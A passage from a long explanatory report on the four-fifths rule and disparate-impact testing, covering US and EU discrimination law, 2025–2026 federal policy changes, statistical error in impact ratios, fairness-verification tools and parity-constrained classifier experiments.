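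But when a plaintiff challenges the qualification itself, the restricted pool is no use. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together these limits excluded 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. The Supreme Court accepted the national figures without requiring data about applicants, because people who knew they fell short might never have applied.

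Business necessity is the other legal counterpart to conditioning. If the employer justifies using the certificate, the result is often the same as conditioning on it, but the burden of proof differs. Under Title VII, the plaintiff in the certificate example presents the 0.69 ratio, and the employer must then justify using the certificate. If the court conditioned on the certificate from the start, the ratio would be 0.90, and the plaintiff might well lose without the employer having to justify anything.

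Conditional statistical parity also omits the last step in a disparate-impact case, the search for a less harmful alternative. Suppose a half-hour practical test predicts performance as well as the certificate and produces a smaller gap. An employer that refuses to use it can lose under Title VII even though the certificate is job-related. A tester who has accepted the certificate as L would not look for the practical test.

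### How a screening rule became a definition

Much of the research on fair classifiers leaves out these later steps. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or less. Software packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 later included the ratio as a metric called "disparate impact".

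Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, call this an "imperfect synecdoche", meaning that researchers gave one part of a legal doctrine the name of the whole. They describe it as epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field make judgements in another without the knowledge it requires. Computer scientists learn to strip away detail so that a method will work in many settings, but Watkins and Chen argue that the rule's meaning depended on the detail they removed. US agencies use the original rule to decide when to look more closely at an employer, whereas software developers use the same number as a target for a model's results, including for loans or bail, which the Guidelines never covered.

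The criticism is fair, and the mistake can lead developers to wrong conclusions about ratios on either side of 0.8. A developer whose tool has a ratio of 0.85 may conclude that it has no disparate impact in the legal sense, although the plaintiffs in *Isabel* and *Jones* proved adverse impact with ratios above 0.8. A developer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 may conclude that it is illegal and try to fix it by giving each racial group its own cut-off. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. Raghavan and Kim also warn that too much emphasis on the ratio can distract from other causes of discrimination.

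The ratio is still a reasonable measurement. A developer avoids most of the problem by calling it an impact ratio, reporting it and giving a separate reason for the threshold.

### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. On June 4, 2026, the EEOC issued an enforcement plan that formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, the National Law Review reports.

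Five days later, the Justice Department issued its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results regardless of intent will make decisions based on race to protect themselves, and that the government may not pressure them into doing what it could not do itself. To keep the statute constitutional, the opinion interprets disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

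On this reading, common requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible link to the job can create liability. Starting with the initial complaint, the plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity. The plaintiff must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account. The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

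The opinion is especially critical of the requirements for validation, which is how an employer shows that a test measures or predicts job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates test results with job performance, 19 for a study showing that the test's content resembles the work, and 25 for a study that measures an underlying trait. It considers these requirements far heavier than Title VII allows and likely to push employers towards making decisions by race.

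Strangely, the 25-page opinion never mentions the four-fifths rule or the 80 percent figure. One of its objections is that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly every hiring decision. But the agencies adopted a tolerance to ignore most small disparities, and an employer with a ratio of 0.9 would not normally have to validate anything. The omission doesn't defeat the argument, since an employer has to sort its applicants by race to calculate the ratio, and *Jones* shows that a ratio near 1 doesn't always protect an employer in court. The consultant in *Isabel* who moved a pass mark to reach four-fifths is also a small example of what worries the Justice Department, although the new mark applied to everyone.

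Former EEOC chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang and other former officials of the agency responded on July 1 with a statement, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They accuse the Justice Department of relying on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and of offering no evidence that the usual reading of Title VII pressures employers to make decisions based on race. They also see disparate impact as one of the few legal reasons for employers to check automated hiring systems, and fear that the opinion would let employers use these systems without validating them.

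The former officials have the better case on the meaning of the statute. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A presumption that the practice is job-related largely removes those burdens. The presumptively valid requirements include high school graduation, one of the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The constitutional question is more open. The majority in *Ricci* declined to answer it, and in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act for reasons much like the Justice Department's. The former officials reply that redistricting is too different from hiring for *Callais* to be a guide.

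The opinion has already led to changes in other regulations. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the hiring rules for federal agencies, removed its references to the Guidelines through an interim rule. Agencies must still use job-related procedures. The rule took effect on July 31, and OPM invited comments for 60 days before deciding whether to keep, revise or withdraw the change. Its practical impact on private employers is limited, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

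The EEOC plans to rescind its own version in two parts. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the interpretive part, which contains the four-fifths rule, is due for final action in November 2026 and would lapse in January 2027. Rescinding the record-keeping duties will take longer and requires public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) finds no explanation for the split in the agency's entries, but a likely reason is that the two parts have different legal force. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) notes that under Title VII the agency can issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore never binding, and an agency can usually withdraw an interpretation without public comment.

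The rescission that Law360 reported as close went to the White House in October. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the four-fifths rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The record-keeping duties also continue. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed the data collection under the Guidelines until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

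### The Montgomery County admissions case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a dispute over admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. A group of parents says the school district designed its admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American students. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), students qualify for a lottery through standardized tests, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores.

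Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, reports that the Court will consider whether people who challenge a neutral policy as intentional discrimination must show that a group is underrepresented compared with its share of the applicants. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented by that measure. This is a constitutional case about a public body's motives, so it doesn't directly concern Title VII or the four-fifths rule.

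The result depends on whom the group is compared with. A group's share of the places is at least its share of the applicants exactly when its selection rate is at least the overall rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group, there are 200 places, and a new policy reduces the group's places from 100 to 70. Its selection rate falls from 33 to 23 percent, while everyone else's rises from 14 to 19 percent. The group has lost 30 places, but its claim would fail the lower courts' test because its selection rate is still higher than that of the other applicants. The parents argue that a government could therefore set a racial target, meet it and avoid any inquiry into its intent.

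Some students at affluent schools do not qualify for the lottery, though their scores would have qualified them at other schools. Conditional on those scores, Asian American applicants may well have a lower selection rate than others, even though their overall rate is higher. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the legitimate factor is the score alone or the score considered together with the student's school.

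Somin thinks the lower courts' approach would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that does well enough. A ruling for the parents would make it easier to prove intent without showing a disparity. It would not decide whether a disparity without intent can be unlawful, which is the issue in Title VII. The case could still affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

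### What remains in Title VII and state law

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and no agency can repeal it. Workers must file a charge with the EEOC before they sue, but they can go to court even if the agency takes no action. Plaintiffs can also treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which may matter for software that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.

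If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose an agreed method of proving that a test is job-related. The National Law Review describes this as the loss of a safe harbour and leaves open whether courts will still find the old validation principles persuasive. The four-fifths rule may remain in use longer than its legal status suggests, because courts have only ever used it as a rule of thumb and can continue to do so.

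Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's employment regulations have long incorporated the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths rule may outlast its federal version in the state where it began. Since October 2025, California's rules have also explicitly covered automated decision systems. Employers must keep related records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested a system for bias. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination, and these also apply to automated hiring tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no threshold.

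### EU law and conditional demographic disparity

EU law has no equivalent of the 80 percent figure. Its equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judges decide case by case how large the disadvantage must be.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the size of a gap between men and women in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met in 1985, giving a ratio of 0.89. The Court said that the difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap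 had persisted for long enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) reviewed the European cases and found no consistent statistical test. Judges had often relied on common sense to decide whether a rule hurt a group. Common sense may work for a ban on headscarves, but an automated system can disadvantage people through combinations of inputs that nobody would think to question. They therefore proposed that courts use conditional demographic disparity as a standard first piece of statistical evidence. By this measure, a group is at a disadvantage if, among people with the same legitimate factor, it makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted.

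For the certificate example, the calculation is:

| | Group B's share of those picked | Group B's share of those rejected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 90 of 390 (23.1%) | 110 of 410 (26.8%) | 3.8 points |
| Without certificate | 27 of 67 (40.3%) | 273 of 633 (43.1%) | 2.8 points |
| All applicants | 117 of 457 (25.6%) | 383 of 1,043 (36.7%) | 11.1 points |

Conditioning on the certificate removes most of the disparity but leaves group B slightly worse off in both strata. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial toolkit that includes the measure, averages the disparities across strata, weighting each by the number of people in the stratum. Here the average is (800 × 3.75 + 700 × 2.83)/1,500, or 3.3 points.

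The disparity in a stratum is zero exactly when the two groups have the same selection rate, so zero in every stratum is the same as conditional statistical parity. Away from zero, the two measures can diverge. Let g be group B's share of the stratum, s the stratum's overall selection rate, and p_A and p_B the two groups' selection rates. Then

disparity = g(1 − g)(p_A − p_B) / (s(1 − s)).

Because of the term g(1 − g), the same selection rates produce a smaller disparity when the group is small. If group B made up 5 percent of certificate holders, selection rates of 50 and 45 percent would give a disparity of about one point instead of 3.8. The impact ratio would be 0.90 in either case. A court that looked only at the size of the disparity would find it harder to detect discrimination against small minorities, who are among those equality law most needs to protect.

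Like the unexplained part of a gap, the weighted average can hide opposite disparities in different strata. If the tool picked 15 percent of group B's applicants without certificates instead of 9 percent, the average would be −3.4 points. That would suggest the tool favours group B, even though it would still pick a smaller share of group B's certificate holders than of group A's.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately propose no threshold. They want judges to decide how much disparity is too much and which factors justify it, and they doubt that a developer could settle either question in advance in software. Their approach avoids the mistake that Watkins and Chen describe, but it leaves European developers without a figure they could use to judge, before releasing a tool, whether a court would accept it.

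## Sampling error in statistical and simulation studies

The tool in the certificate example picked 90 of group B's 200 certificate holders. If a different 200 people from the same population had applied, it might have picked 80 or 79. Group A's rate was 50 percent, so with 80 picked the impact ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the tool would pass, but with 79 it would fail. An auditor usually has only one set of applicants, so chance alone can put the observed ratio on the wrong side of the threshold.

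### The standard error of the ratio

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[(1−p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1−p₂)/(n₂p₂)].

A selection rate p based on n independent applicants has a variance of p(1−p)/n. Statisticians use the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates because the ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes its errors lopsided. Taking the logarithm of a rate divides small errors by p, so the variance becomes approximately (1−p)/(np). The variance of the log ratio is the sum of this quantity for the two groups.

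To get a 95 percent interval, the tester multiplies the standard error by 1.96, takes the exponential, and divides and multiplies the observed ratio by the result. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95 percent of samples.

| | Observed ratio | Standard error of the log | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.76 to 1.07 |
| Without certificate | 0.90 | 0.237 | 0.57 to 1.43 |
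| All applicants | 0.69 | 0.092 | 0.57 to 0.82 |

All three intervals include 0.8, so we can't tell from any of them whether the true ratio is above or below the threshold. The overall interval excludes 1, so group B's overall rate is almost certainly lower than group A's, but the data don't quite show that it is less than four-fifths of group A's.

The width of the interval depends more on how many people are selected than on how many apply. There are nearly as many applicants without certificates (700) as with them (800), but the interval for those without is much wider because the tool picked only 67 of them.

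A tester can also put a symmetric interval around the ratio itself, without taking logarithms. This direct method gives an interval of 0.74 to 1.06 for certificate holders. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) compares the two methods on household incomes in all 50 US states. In 21 of 1,500 comparisons, the log method found a disparity when a plain test of the difference did not, and the samples in those cases had at most 52 people. The article recommends the direct method for large samples because it is more conservative, and the log method for samples of about 50 or fewer, where the direct method gives erratic results.

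Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that significance tests are needed only for drawing conclusions about a wider population. For these 1,500 applicants, the ratio is 0.69, with no margin of error. An employer that plans to use the tool again needs the interval, because the next applicants will be different people.

The formula also assumes that each applicant's result is independent of the others'. Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984), in *What Happened in Hazelwood*, doubt that hiring data meet such assumptions. In one of their calculations, 40 of 100 people in one group succeed and 60 of 100 in the other, a gap of 2.83 standard errors. If those people come in clusters of four who succeed or fail together, as classmates with the same training might, each group has only 25 independent results, and the gap shrinks to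 1.41 standard errors. Intervals that ignore such clustering are too narrow.

### False alarms and misses

The four-fifths rule can flag a fair procedure or miss an unfair one. A year after the Uniform Guidelines appeared, *Management Science* published two analyses of these errors. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated both error rates for two and three groups over a range of true pass rates, and found that both could be large. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated exact error rates for an employer that fills a fixed number of places, and reached similar conclusions.

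The normal approximation shows roughly how large the problem is. The table assumes two groups of equal size. In the fair procedure both groups have the same true rate, and in the unfair one the second group's true rate is 0.7 times the first's.

| Higher true rate | Applicants per group | Rule flags the fair procedure | Rule misses the unfair one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 500 | Under 1% | 4% |
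| 10% | 100 | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 500 | 24% | 27% |

With 500 applicants per group and a selection rate of 50 percent, the four-fifths rule works well. With 100 per group and a rate of 10 percent, it is nearly useless, because it flags most fair procedures and misses two-fifths of the unfair ones. Even with 1,000 applicants per group, it would flag about a tenth of fair procedures that select 10 percent.

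Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who use two successive hurdles. They drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so every violation was a false alarm, and varied the size of the pool (200, 400 or 2,000) and the share of minority applicants. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them (24 people) from the minority, and selection rates of 10 or 30 percent on the predictors, the rule gave false alarms 10 to 35 percent of the time. In a group of 24, one more or one fewer selection changes the selection rate by over four percentage points.

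In a second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups realistic differences in test scores. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the rule about 75 percent of the time. The simulated groups did differ on the test, so most of these violations were not false alarms in the statistical sense.

### Significance tests

A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true selection rates were equal. The usual version, which is the basis for the courts' standard deviations, divides the gap by its standard error and counts a result of about two or more as significant. In the certificate example, the result is 1.2 for certificate holders, 0.4 for the other applicants and 4.2 overall.

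Fisher's exact test is for small samples. It holds the total number of selections fixed and calculates how often assigning them at random among the applicants would produce a split at least as uneven. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have violated the rule in the other direction. Fisher's test gives a probability of 1 for the smaller firm, because five hires cannot be split more evenly, and about 0.14 for the larger one. Raghavan and Kim rightly call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, but its probability is still well above the usual significance threshold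 of 0.05.

Fisher's test tends to be too cautious. A common adjustment, Lancaster's mid-P, counts only half the probability of the observed result. *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test* found in simulations that the adjustment detected more real disparities than Fisher's test while keeping false alarms close to the intended rate. The ordinary test sometimes detected slightly more, but it controlled false alarms less well in very small samples. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared the ordinary test with alternatives designed for small samples and concluded that continuing to use the ordinary test was reasonably well justified.

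Two groups' rates can differ significantly even when their separate 95 percent intervals overlap, so it is a mistake to test for a difference by checking for overlap, as some legal scholars recommend. Suppose an employer picks 50 percent of 400 applicants from one group and 42 percent of 400 from another. The intervals, roughly 45 to 55 percent and 37 to 47 percent, overlap, but the gap between the rates is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant.

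A significance test limits false alarms to about 5 percent by design, but this makes it more likely to miss real disparities. With 100 applicants per group and true rates of 50 and 35 percent, the ordinary test misses the disparity 43 percent of the time, about twice as often as the four-fifths rule. With true rates of 10 and 7 percent, it misses the disparity 88 percent of the time. Morris and Lobsenz (2000) found that the difference test and a test based on the log ratio both had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real disparity. They suggested accepting more false alarms or testing in one direction only.

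In large samples, by contrast, small gaps become significant. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), 248 of 277 Black clerks and 453 of 469 white clerks had passed a test for promotion. The ratio of pass rates was 0.93. The gap was nearly four standard errors, but the courts did not consider it substantial. Meier and his co-authors also calculate that an employer with 320 applicants from each group and true pass rates of 65 and 70 percent has a 23 percent chance of a significant result and well under a 1 percent chance of violating the four-fifths rule.

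A difference can be statistically significant even when one group is small, though courts sometimes assume otherwise. In a 1979 case about a fire captains' exam, 417 of 562 white candidates and 5 of 12 Black candidates passed. The judge worried about the small number of Black candidates and apparently had no significance test. Meier and his co-authors ran Fisher's test and got a probability of 0.019, below their threshold of 0.025.

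Raghavan and Kim note that a given gap between selection rates is easier to detect when the rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. A gap of five percentage points becomes significant at about 80 applicants per group if the rates are 0.1 and 5.1 percent, but only at about 770 if they are 50 and 55 percent. A given ratio, however, is harder to detect when selection is rare. It takes about eight times as many applicants for rates of 10 and 8 percent to differ significantly as for rates of 50 and 40 percent.

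### Requiring both tests

Many researchers would flag an employer only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant. Meier and his co-authors defend this combination, which they take to be the proper reading of the EEOC's rule. They say the California regulation behind the federal rule required both. Their main argument is that small differences between groups are normal even without discrimination, and that if significance is the only standard, a large enough employer will almost certainly be found at fault for them.

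The two tests disagree in real cases. In 1977 PPG Industries hired 86 of 2,499 white applicants and 24 of 1,050 Black applicants for utility crew jobs. The ratio was 0.66, but the gap was not statistically significant. In *Jackson v. Nassau County* (1976), 99 of 113 white candidates and 40 of 55 Black candidates passed a civil service exam. That gap was significant, but the ratio was 0.83. The combined test would flag neither case because it requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

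Roth and colleagues found that adding a significance test removed many of the four-fifths rule's false alarms. They used Fisher's test for pools of 200 and 400 and a close variant of the ordinary chi-square test for pools of 2,000. In the simulations with real differences in test scores, the added test reduced the number of flags only somewhat.

The combined test applies whichever half is stricter. With two groups of equal size and a higher rate of 50 percent, an observed ratio of 0.8 becomes significant at about 190 applicants per group. The result depends on the significance test below that number and on the four-fifths rule above it. If the higher rate is 10 percent, the crossover comes at about 1,570 applicants per group. The combination is therefore a sensible protection for large employers, but for small or highly selective ones it is hardly different from a significance test alone,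 and applicants are harmed by the disparities it misses.

In *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, Murphy and Jacobs propose to protect large employers more directly by never counting small differences as adverse impact, even when they are statistically significant. That goes further than the Labor Department's 2020 rules for federal contractors, which required significance first and then used a sliding scale. Officials were unlikely to find discrimination if the ratio was above 0.8, likely to do so between 0.7 and 0.8, and very likely below 0.7. When few applicants succeeded, officials could also look at the gap in success rates. Action was unlikely if the gap was two percentage points or less and very likely if it was more than five. The department could depart from both scales. A scale is better than a single cut-off because a ratio of 0.79 is hardly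 different from 0.81.

Even the combined test shows only that the true rates probably differ and that the observed ratio is below 0.8, not that the true ratio is below 0.8. The certificate example meets both conditions overall, with a gap of 4.2 standard errors and a ratio of 0.69, but its interval extends to 0.82. Evidence of an actual violation requires comparing the ratio with 0.8 directly. The one-sided version of that test requires the upper 95 percent limit to be below 0.8, and here it is 0.801.

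### Many strata and pooled ratios

Conditioning increases sampling error because it divides the same applicants into smaller groups. It also requires more comparisons, which makes a false alarm more likely. A fair tool tested separately at the 5 percent significance level in each of 20 independent strata has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result. The four-fifths rule has a higher false alarm rate, 11 percent, when each group has 100 applicants and the selection rate is 50 percent, so a fair tool would fail in at least one of ten such strata about 70 percent of the time.

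The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. Another is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the results declared significant. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* applies both to an apartment complex that limits occupancy to one person more than the number of bedrooms. Its three tests compare how this limit and looser official guidelines affect families with children. The smallest probability is 0.026, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/3, or 0.017. The article favors the false discovery rate, which makes the result significant at slightly under 0.08. But the Bonferroni correction also gives 0.078 (0.026 × 3), so the result changes mostly because the limit is looser than 0.05.

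A correction makes real disparities harder to detect in strata that are already small. Pooling avoids this by combining the strata into one estimate. Epidemiologists have long used the Mantel–Haenszel ratio for this purpose. If x_A and x_B are the numbers selected in a stratum, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and N their total, the pooled ratio is

Σ (x_B n_A / N) / Σ (x_A n_B / N).

The certificate example gives (67.5 + 15.4)/(75 + 17.1), or 0.90, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.76 to 1.06. This is only slightly narrower than the interval for certificate holders alone, because the other stratum has few selections. The method is more useful with dozens of small strata. It doesn't calculate a ratio within each stratum, so it can include a stratum in which nobody from group A succeeded, and a stratum with members of only one group adds nothing to either sum.

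The pooled ratio is a good summary if the true ratio is about the same in every stratum. If it isn't, pooling can hide a violation. Suppose the tool picked only 15 of group B's 300 applicants without certificates instead of 27. The ratio in that stratum would be 0.5, and the gap would be significant on its own, but the pooled ratio would still be 0.83. Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel, as they do in the unexplained part of a gap. If the tool picked 45 of those 300 applicants, the pooled ratio would be 1.01.

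Conditional statistical parity requires parity in every stratum, so a pooled ratio can't establish it. A tester should report each stratum's ratio and interval along with the pooled ratio, which may reveal a consistent disadvantage that no single stratum is large enough to show.

### Showing that the ratio exceeds the threshold

Cascio and Aguinis warn employers against concluding from a non-significant gap that their tool is fair, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference. Among the applicants without certificates, the data are compatible with a ratio of 1 but also with a ratio of 0.6.

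To show that the ratio exceeds τ, the tester has to assume a violation until the data rule it out, which means the lower end of the interval must be above τ. The table gives the approximate number of applicants needed in each of two equal groups for an 80 percent chance of meeting this condition, with τ = 0.8 and a 95 percent interval.

| Higher true rate | True ratio 1 | True ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
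| 50% | 320 | 1,260 |
| 10% | 2,840 | 10,800 |

Most employers have too few applicants to reach these numbers. If the true rates in the certificate example equal the observed rates, the employer would need more than four times as many certificate holders and about 32 times as many applicants without certificates.

A tester who wants to show that the ratio exceeds τ in every stratum does not need a Bonferroni correction. The tester can wrongly reach that conclusion only if a stratum whose ratio does not exceed τ passes its own test, and that test already limits the chance of this error. But every stratum has to pass, so two independent strata with an 80 percent chance each have only a 64 percent chance of both passing.

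A small sample often can't show whether an employer complies, so the results for small employers depend largely on which way the burden of proof runs. If they pass unless the data prove a violation, most will pass, and they have a reason not to collect more data. If they fail unless the data prove compliance, most will fail, including the fair ones. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" cannot report that the data are inconclusive.

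### Checking a program against a population model

Software can avoid the shortage of applicants by simulating them. The tools FairSquare (by Albarghouthi and colleagues) and VeriFair (by Bastani and colleagues) both take a decision program and a population model, a second program that generates random applicants. They then check whether the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is at least 1 − ε for that population.

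FairSquare calculates selection rates by numerical integration, without sampling. A selection rate is the total probability, under the population model, of the applicants whom the program would accept. The method is slow for complicated programs, and the largest neural network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37 parameters.

VeriFair draws applicants instead. After each draw, it updates the estimated selection rates and calculates how far they could be from the true ones. It combines these margins into a margin for the ratio, and stops when the whole range is on one side of the threshold. An ordinary confidence interval would not be valid here, because a program that checks its results after every draw has many chances to stop on a misleading one. Bastani and colleagues therefore use a wider margin that holds whenever the program stops. For n draws and an error probability δ, it is

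√[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)) / n].

An employer that recalculates its impact ratio every month and stops when the figure looks good has the same problem, usually without the correction.

Simulated applicants take very little compute to generate, so VeriFair can use a far stricter confidence level than any study of real applicants. Bastani and colleagues set the chance of a wrong answer at one in ten billion. At that level, a million draws per group would determine each selection rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. VeriFair took under 12 minutes to check a sketch-classifying neural network with about 16 million parameters. It was also faster than FairSquare on the 12 largest problems in FairSquare's benchmark.

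VeriFair can also check conditional statistical parity. It discards simulated applicants who lack the certificate and tests the ratio among the rest, then does the same for the stratum without the certificate. Both inequalities must hold. A rare stratum takes longer to check because the program discards more simulated applicants.

However, all this certainty applies only to the simulated population. In an example that Bastani and colleagues adapted from FairSquare, a program offers a job to anyone who went to a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. The population model gives men an average of 15 years' experience and women ten. If we take the standard deviation to be five years, the program accepts 98 percent of men and 84 percent of women, so the ratio is 0.86 and the program passes the 0.8 threshold. If women averaged eight years, the program would accept 73 percent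 of them and fail with a ratio of 0.75.

Either tool would give the correct answer for each model, but neither can determine which model describes the people who will apply. If the employer estimates women's average experience from 50 past applicants, the model will contain sampling error that VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion chance of error doesn't include. A certificate of fairness based on a single population model is only as reliable as the evidence for that model, so verification is most useful for showing how the ratio would change under different assumptions about the applicants.

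## Experiments with classifiers trained to pass parity tests

Researchers can also run parity tests on records of real people instead of an invented population of applicants. Most of these experiments reuse a few public datasets, such as the German credit data, the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, and the Adult data, which are US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In some experiments, researchers only measure an ordinary classifier's selection rates. In others, they change the data, the training or the cut-offs until the classifier passes, and then measure how much accuracy it loses.

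### An ordinary credit model

Verma and Rubin did not try to make their credit model fair. They repeatedly trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on 90 percent of the German data and tested it on the other 10 percent, with sex and marital status among the inputs. Their results include four comparisons between the shares of men and women with a good predicted score:

| Applicants compared | Men | Women | Ratio (lower/higher) | Verma and Rubin's verdict | Verdict at τ = 0.8 |
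|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.93 | Fail | Pass |
| Same loan amount, credit history, employment and age | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.94 | Pass | Pass |
| Good credit in reality | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Bad credit in reality | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 | Fail | Fail |

Verma and Rubin set no tolerance, and they judged that the model failed the first comparison and passed the second, although the two ratios are almost the same. Both ratios pass at a threshold of 0.8 and fail at 0.95. The ratio is below 0.8 only among applicants with bad credit, so equalized odds is the one test the model fails at that threshold.

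The conditional result is weak evidence because four controls divide the applicants into many strata, but Verma and Rubin report only one pair of rates and don't say which control values it applies to. Both rates are far below the overall ones, so the model must approve applicants at much higher rates in some other strata. The criterion requires parity in those strata too.

### The price of parity in Broward County

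Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what the downsides would be if courts imposed several parity criteria on pretrial detention. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants, including whether police arrested each one for a violent crime within two years. They built their own risk model from these records, which did not use race and ranked defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS. They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants.

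Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single risk threshold. In Broward County, that meant detaining 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. If release is the favourable decision, the selection rates are 60 and 82 percent. The impact ratio is therefore 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the rule fails the four-fifths test.

If a court must satisfy statistical parity, the best rule usually has a different risk cut-off for each group. A court that has to detain 30 percent of each group prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30 percent of each, and the groups have different distributions of risk. It might detain black defendants whose risk is at least 20 percent and white defendants whose risk is at least 10 percent. Under conditional statistical parity, the same reasoning applies within each stratum, so the cut-off depends on both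 the defendant's group and the legitimate factor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that such rules are optimal and that the groups' cut-offs would be equal only by an unlikely coincidence.

For conditional statistical parity, they used the number of prior convictions as L, grouped into four bins: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. They also tested predictive equality, which requires equal detention rates among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data. "Low-risk" detainees are those the unconstrained rule would have released.

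| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Low-risk detainees per 1,000 defendants | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 51 | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 42 | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 30 | 4% |

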